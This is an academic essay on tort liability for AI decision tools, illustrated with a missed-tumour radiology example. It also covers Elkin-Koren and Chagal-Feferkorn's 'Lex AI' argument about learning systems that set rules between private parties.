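It is a greater obstacle when the program finds patterns that people cannot see. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, points out that the errors of such tools are often difficult to tell from their successes. Suppose a program predicts from thousands of measurements that a patient can safely go home, and she dies that night. Her doctors may testify that they would have kept her in the hospital. But the hospital bought the program because it detects things that doctors miss, so their disagreement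 does not show that its advice was unreasonable. The advice may have been right for patients like her, or it may have been a mistake that a better program would have avoided.

This is a problem for Chagal-Feferkorn because her purposive test tends to take systems out of products liability when their makers cannot predict what they will do, and some of these systems will also be the hardest to judge by reasonableness. Selbst doubts that courts can solve the problem alone. Negligence law usually adapts to a new technology as people become familiar with it, but AI changes quickly, works differently across settings, and often remains a company secret. Selbst therefore thinks legislators should at least require AI to be transparent and interpretable, and that other kinds of regulation may protect injured people better.

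### Three rival approaches to a missed tumour

The case of the missed tumour also shows where the main alternatives differ. Suppose doctors miss 100 of every 1,000 such tumours and the program misses 60, but any competent radiologist would have seen the tumour it missed in this patient.

Abbott would judge the program under negligence if its supplier could show that the program was safer than a reasonable person. This supplier probably could, since the program misses fewer tumours than doctors do. The court would then examine the program's act instead of its design, as if a person had read the scan. The patient should win, because a competent radiologist would have seen her tumour. If the shadow had been too faint for a competent radiologist to see, she should lose.

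Abbott then argues that once computers are safer than people and practical to use in their place, courts should judge people by what a computer would have done. A radiologist who missed a tumour that the program would have caught would be liable even if she had done her best. She could still read scans herself, but at her own risk. Eventually, courts would compare computers with other computers.

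Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau expect existing malpractice law to move in a similar direction on its own, requiring machine diagnosis once it proves better than human diagnosis. They warn that such a duty could lead doctors to rely too much on machines, which could eventually make medicine less safe. A program's better average also does not determine what a doctor should do for one patient, particularly if she can see something the program has missed.

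Selbst is concerned with doctors who use a program for advice but make the final decision themselves. If the program misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees that the scan is clear, the patient can sue her for malpractice, and the court will expect her to understand her tools well enough to use them with care. Selbst wants to preserve this duty because otherwise professionals could escape responsibility by "buying a fancier computer" and leaving the manufacturer to pay. The patient has a good claim if the tumour was obvious, but not if it was invisible to the radiologist, because greater care would not have revealed the program's error. A radiologist who has to check hundreds of results a day may miss even a visible error, and it is unclear how much attention the law can reasonably demand of her.

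This adds to Chagal-Feferkorn's proposal more than it competes with it. A court could ask both whether the program's advice was reasonable and whether the radiologist was right to follow it. The patient with the invisible tumour could then at least bring a claim over the advice, although it might be hard to prove that the advice was unreasonable.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, objects that a purely human benchmark is too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. But there are often too few algorithms to compare with one another, so Diamantis proposes a hybrid standard. An algorithm is negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all the people and algorithms doing the same task. The table applies this standard to the missed tumours in two years, the second after a better program has come into use.

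| Who reads the scans | Missed per 1,000 tumours | Tumours in year 1 | Missed in year 1 | Tumours in year 10 | Missed in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| First program | 60 | 10,000 | 600 | 10,000 | 600 |
| Newer program | 20 | none | none | 60,000 | 1,200 |
| **All together** | | **100,000** | **9,600** | **100,000** | **4,800** |

In year 1 the combined rate is 96 missed tumours per 1,000. The first program misses 60, so it is not negligent, and the patient loses her case even though any competent radiologist would have seen her tumour. By year 10 the combined rate has fallen to 48, so the same program, which still misses 60, is now negligent. Diamantis intends the standard to tighten as algorithms improve and spread. It should also encourage companies to release only algorithms that make people safer overall.

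While there is only one program, however, the combined rate is an average of the doctors' rate and the program's own, so the program's rate is below that average whenever the program misses fewer tumours than the doctors do. During that period, the hybrid standard is therefore no stricter than the human benchmark, which Diamantis considers too low.

Under ordinary negligence law, courts can sometimes raise a benchmark before better competitors appear. In *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case that Abbott cites, the Washington Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for failing to give a patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people her age. A court could similarly find that a program should have used a simple extra check, even if the program already outperformed most doctors.

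The hybrid standard would be simpler to apply where injuries are easy to count. It avoids arguments about what happened inside an opaque program and doesn't require an expert to reread the scan. But the rates have to come from similar cases. If a hospital gives the program only the clearest scans, its low error rate is weak evidence of how it compares with doctors. The standard would also be hard to use for bail decisions, where officials can count only some of the mistakes. And because it relies on the program's overall record, it could leave a patient without compensation for an obvious blunder. That would add another anomaly to Chagal-Feferkorn's original comparison between a doctor and a program, since a radiologist with an excellent record can still be negligent in a single case.

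### Who gets sued?

Applying the same rule to people and machines may not make them bear the same costs. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes how people may prefer human decision-makers to algorithms even though the algorithms generally perform better. Victims who share this aversion may be quicker to sue when a machine hurts them. In a survey experiment that tested this, victims were significantly more likely to sue over the actions of an autonomous vehicle than over those of a human driver, even though the same negligence rule applied to both.

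How much this matters depends on the size of the gap and on how safe the machines are. In a hypothetical case where 30 of every 100 victims sue over a driverless car and 20 of every 100 sue over a human driver, with the same chance of success and the same damages, the driverless car incurs 50 percent more liability per accident. But if it has half as many accidents, its total liability is still 25 percent lower. People's survey answers may also differ from what they do after a real crash, when they have to find a lawyer and the other side may offer to settle.

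The result weakens the hope that a common standard would lead to equal treatment of people and machines. But it gives no reason to prefer products liability, because the experiment compared two kinds of defendant under one rule. People who are more willing to sue a machine for negligence may be just as willing to sue its maker over a defect.

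## What changes when AI systems set the rules between private parties?

Private parties can set rules, as legislatures and courts do. A website's operator, for example, sets rules for visitors through what the site's pages let them do. In *Lex AI: Revisiting Private Ordering by Design*, Niva Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn ask what happens when such rules come from a learning system instead of a programmer. Elkin-Koren, who supervised Chagal-Feferkorn's doctorate, is a former dean of Haifa's law faculty and now a professor at Tel Aviv University, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

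The article appeared in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2021), in an issue drawn from two symposia, one on race and technology law and one on *Lex Informatica*, an article by the late law professor Joel Reidenberg. Katyal (2022) summarises and quotes Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn's argument in *Lex Reformatica*, the foreword to the issue.

### Rules built into technology

Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that network design and system configuration impose rules on users, much as law does. He took the name from *lex mercatoria*, the customs that medieval merchants developed as they traded across borders, which gave them some basic fairness wherever they traded. Internet users in the 1990s also crossed borders and met conflicting laws, and Reidenberg thought technical design could do for them what custom had done for the merchants.

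The flat-sharing site Roommates.com, which another article in the Berkeley issue discusses, had a rule of this kind. It required users to give their age, gender, sexual orientation and family status in a questionnaire, although no statute obliges people looking for a room to disclose these things. A rule like this also enforces itself, because users can't get past a form that rejects blank answers, whereas a driver can break a speed limit unnoticed.

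Two organisations sued Roommates.com for housing discrimination. American websites are generally immune from liability for what their users post, but a federal appeals court held that this immunity did not fully protect Roommates.com, because the site had made users answer questions that could lead to discrimination. The site's rule was at least easy to find, because someone at the company had written the questions and the judges could read them.

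Reidenberg thought law was inevitable online because people's practices and needs give rise to it. Kaminski, in an article for the same issue, contrasts him with early internet writers who imagined a frontier beyond the reach of governments. Reidenberg did not see design as a way to escape the law. He wanted governments to rely less on direct regulation and more on influencing technical standards before any harm occurred.

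### From written rules to learned ones

Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn use the name "Lex AI" for governance by systems that base their decisions on data. Their example is personalised recommendations. As Katyal explains, they count these systems as a form of governance because the systems generate norms and affect how people behave, even though users can ignore a recommendation. Both companies and public bodies can use such systems.

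Suppose a flat-sharing site dropped its questionnaire and let a learning system choose which rooms to show each person. The system might detect that people who message late at night rarely get replies, and stop showing them the most popular rooms. Nobody at the company would have written that rule. It would affect only some users, and it might change the following week as new messages came in. People looking for a room would have no way of knowing which ones had been left off their list.

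A lawsuit against Facebook involved a similar harm, although people had chosen the rule. Facebook had let advertisers exclude racial groups from seeing their housing ads. A learning system could produce much the same exclusion without any advertiser asking for it.

AI companies still set some rules through written terms. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2025) looks at the terms and conditions that come with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. Few customers read such terms, but they could. A court can also interpret them in a dispute, while a rule that an AI system has learned may have no text to interpret.

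Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn see this as a problem for democracy, because people cannot easily debate whether a norm fits their values if nobody has stated it. Rąb (2025) describes much the same development under the name "lex algorithmica" and likewise objects that prediction takes the place of argument. Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn are more hopeful than Rąb. They warn that failing to govern these systems could partly undo democracy, but they also think AI might help to remake it.

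### Does the case for private ordering survive?

Private ordering means that private parties, rather than the state, make and enforce their own rules. Verstein (2019), in *Privatizing Personalized Law*, gives the example of diamond dealers, whose associations, like sports leagues, write their own rules, judge disputes in their own tribunals and punish offenders without going to court.

Much of the case for leaving such groups alone is that they understand their own intentions better than a judge does. Alarie and Yoon (2023) explain in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Private Ordering* that courts often defer to private arrangements for this reason. Law and economics scholars often use the line between public and private to decide how far the state should intervene. If Lex AI counts as private ordering, its operators can therefore argue that regulators should keep out.

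Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn reject the idea that a recommendation system is private ordering at its best, even though it gathers the choices of millions of people without any official telling them what to want. They write that Lex AI "does not provide a reliable signaling of people's preferences and choices". The system has to infer what people want from what they do, and its own predictions influence what they do next.

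This can go wrong in a music app, for example. Suppose its listeners like folk and jazz equally and play half of whatever it recommends, but the app happens to start with far more folk.

| | Folk songs recommended | Folk songs played | Jazz songs recommended | Jazz songs played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 180 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Second month | 190 | 95 | 10 | 5 |

After the first month, folk leads by nine plays to one. If the app mistakes this for its listeners' taste and recommends even more folk, the lead grows to nineteen to one, although nobody's taste has changed.

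A competent designer would avoid this mistake by comparing the share of recommended songs that people played, which is 50 percent for both folk and jazz. The problem is harder if a year of folk has made people like folk more. They may now play 60 percent of the folk songs and 40 percent of the jazz, and the designer can no longer tell what they would have liked without the app. This is closer to Katyal's summary of the argument, that Lex AI constructs people's will rather than collecting it. Radio stations also shape taste, but nobody treats a station's playlist as evidence of what each listener wants.

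Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn also point to an imbalance of power between these systems and their users. Alarie and Yoon are more optimistic, and suggest that AI could even out differences in information and bargaining power. Both views may be right, depending on whom the AI serves. A tenant gains power if she can use a program to check her lease for unusual terms. But when a site uses a program to decide which rooms she sees, the site gains power.

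Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn conclude that Lex AI is "closer in nature to public ordering", though people can easily mistake it for private ordering. A central process makes decisions that affect many people, who do not govern themselves as the diamond dealers do. But Lex AI is not much like a state either, because its rules come from changing predictions based on many people's data and are harder to foresee than a government's commands. Katyal calls it a "unicorn", a type of governance with some of the problems of collective action but without some of the usual advantages of private ordering.

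One weakness in this conclusion is that ordinary private ordering may not be entirely private. In *What's So Private about Private Ordering?* (put online by Cambridge University Press in 2024), Sagy disputes the standard view that private orders arise among equals without help from the state. Sagy links them to social hierarchy and shows that the state often deliberately helps create them. Similarly, Hannah Bloch-Wehba argues in the Berkeley issue that law enforcement agencies strongly influence the supposedly private rules online platforms use to remove content.

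If diamond dealers and social media companies also depend on hierarchy and the state, Lex AI is less unusual. That is more a reason to examine the older private rules closely than to trust the new ones, because it doesn't make Lex AI's picture of people's preferences any more reliable.

### Governing a data ecosystem

Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn recommend that policymakers treat Lex AI as a data ecosystem instead of a set of designed rules. Many parties, some of them unidentified, can influence what a system learns, and a regulator who examined only the code would miss them. The code of the navigation app Waze, for example, would show an inspector how the app weighs drivers' traffic reports, but not which reports were false. Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn therefore recommend questioning the data as well as the design, and involving more of the people with a stake in the system.

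Calling something an ecosystem risks letting everyone in it blame someone else. Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn warn that the influence of many parties should not shield anyone from liability for design and deployment choices. Kaminski's view that technology reflects choices and is never neutral or inevitable supports this. Someone chose the system's objective, even if nobody chose a particular rule it learned.

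A company's choice of how to measure success can matter more than any single decision its system makes. Cohen, in the same issue, argues that platforms drive users toward extremist speech by relying on measures of engagement, and that acting against particular posts or speakers does little to stop this. If so, regulators would do better to ask why a company measures success by engagement than to argue with it about individual posts.

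The right time for regulators to check a system is less clear. Elkin-Koren and Chagal-Feferkorn think that scrutiny before a system goes into use may be impossible, because the system keeps changing with its data. Ifeoma Ajunwa, who writes about automated video interviews in the same issue, has more confidence in early intervention. Job candidates usually cannot tell whether a program has discriminated against them, so enforcement that depends on their complaints will often come too late. Ajunwa would apply the existing American guidelines on employee selection to the design of these programs, including what data they collect and how their makers validate them.

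These positions can be combined. Before a company launches an interview program, a regulator can forbid the program to analyse candidates' accents. The regulator cannot know in advance what the program will infer from candidates' answers, but can keep testing it with made-up candidates who differ in only one respect. Such tests would cost money and would miss any pattern nobody thought to test for.

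Some people hope that AI could instead make the law perfect. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Guenther, 2026) critically examines two versions of this hope. In one, AI refines legal norms until they give a single correct answer in every case. In the other, AI controls behaviour so well that nobody breaks the norms. The second would worsen the problem of public debate, because societies often discover that a rule is bad when somebody breaks it and defends the decision in court.

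### Rules before harm and payment after it

Chagal-Feferkorn's tort articles are about who should pay after someone has been harmed. *Lex AI* is about rules that influence people before they act, whether or not anyone is later hurt. Unpredictability is a problem in both cases because it limits what a maker can prevent and, according to *Lex AI*, what a regulator can check in advance.

If a system is too unpredictable to inspect properly before its release, the threat of paying for harm afterwards becomes more important. But under the purposive test, that same unpredictability is a reason to doubt that products liability should apply. The two positions are consistent only if another form of liability applies instead, such as the reasonable algorithm standard. The warning that an ecosystem should not be a shield against liability suggests that Chagal-Feferkorn would want this.

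Even then, tort law would not address much of what worries her and Elkin-Koren. The person who never saw the most popular rooms has no physical injury or damaged property, and probably doesn't know she has lost anything. Europe's new product liability directive does not cover such a loss. The reasonable algorithm standard would not help much either, because it is applied to one harmful decision at a time. Leaving one room off one list may be reasonable, even if thousands of similar omissions keep the same people out of a neighbourhood. Finding that pattern would require comparing what the site shows different users, which no individual user can do from her own screen.
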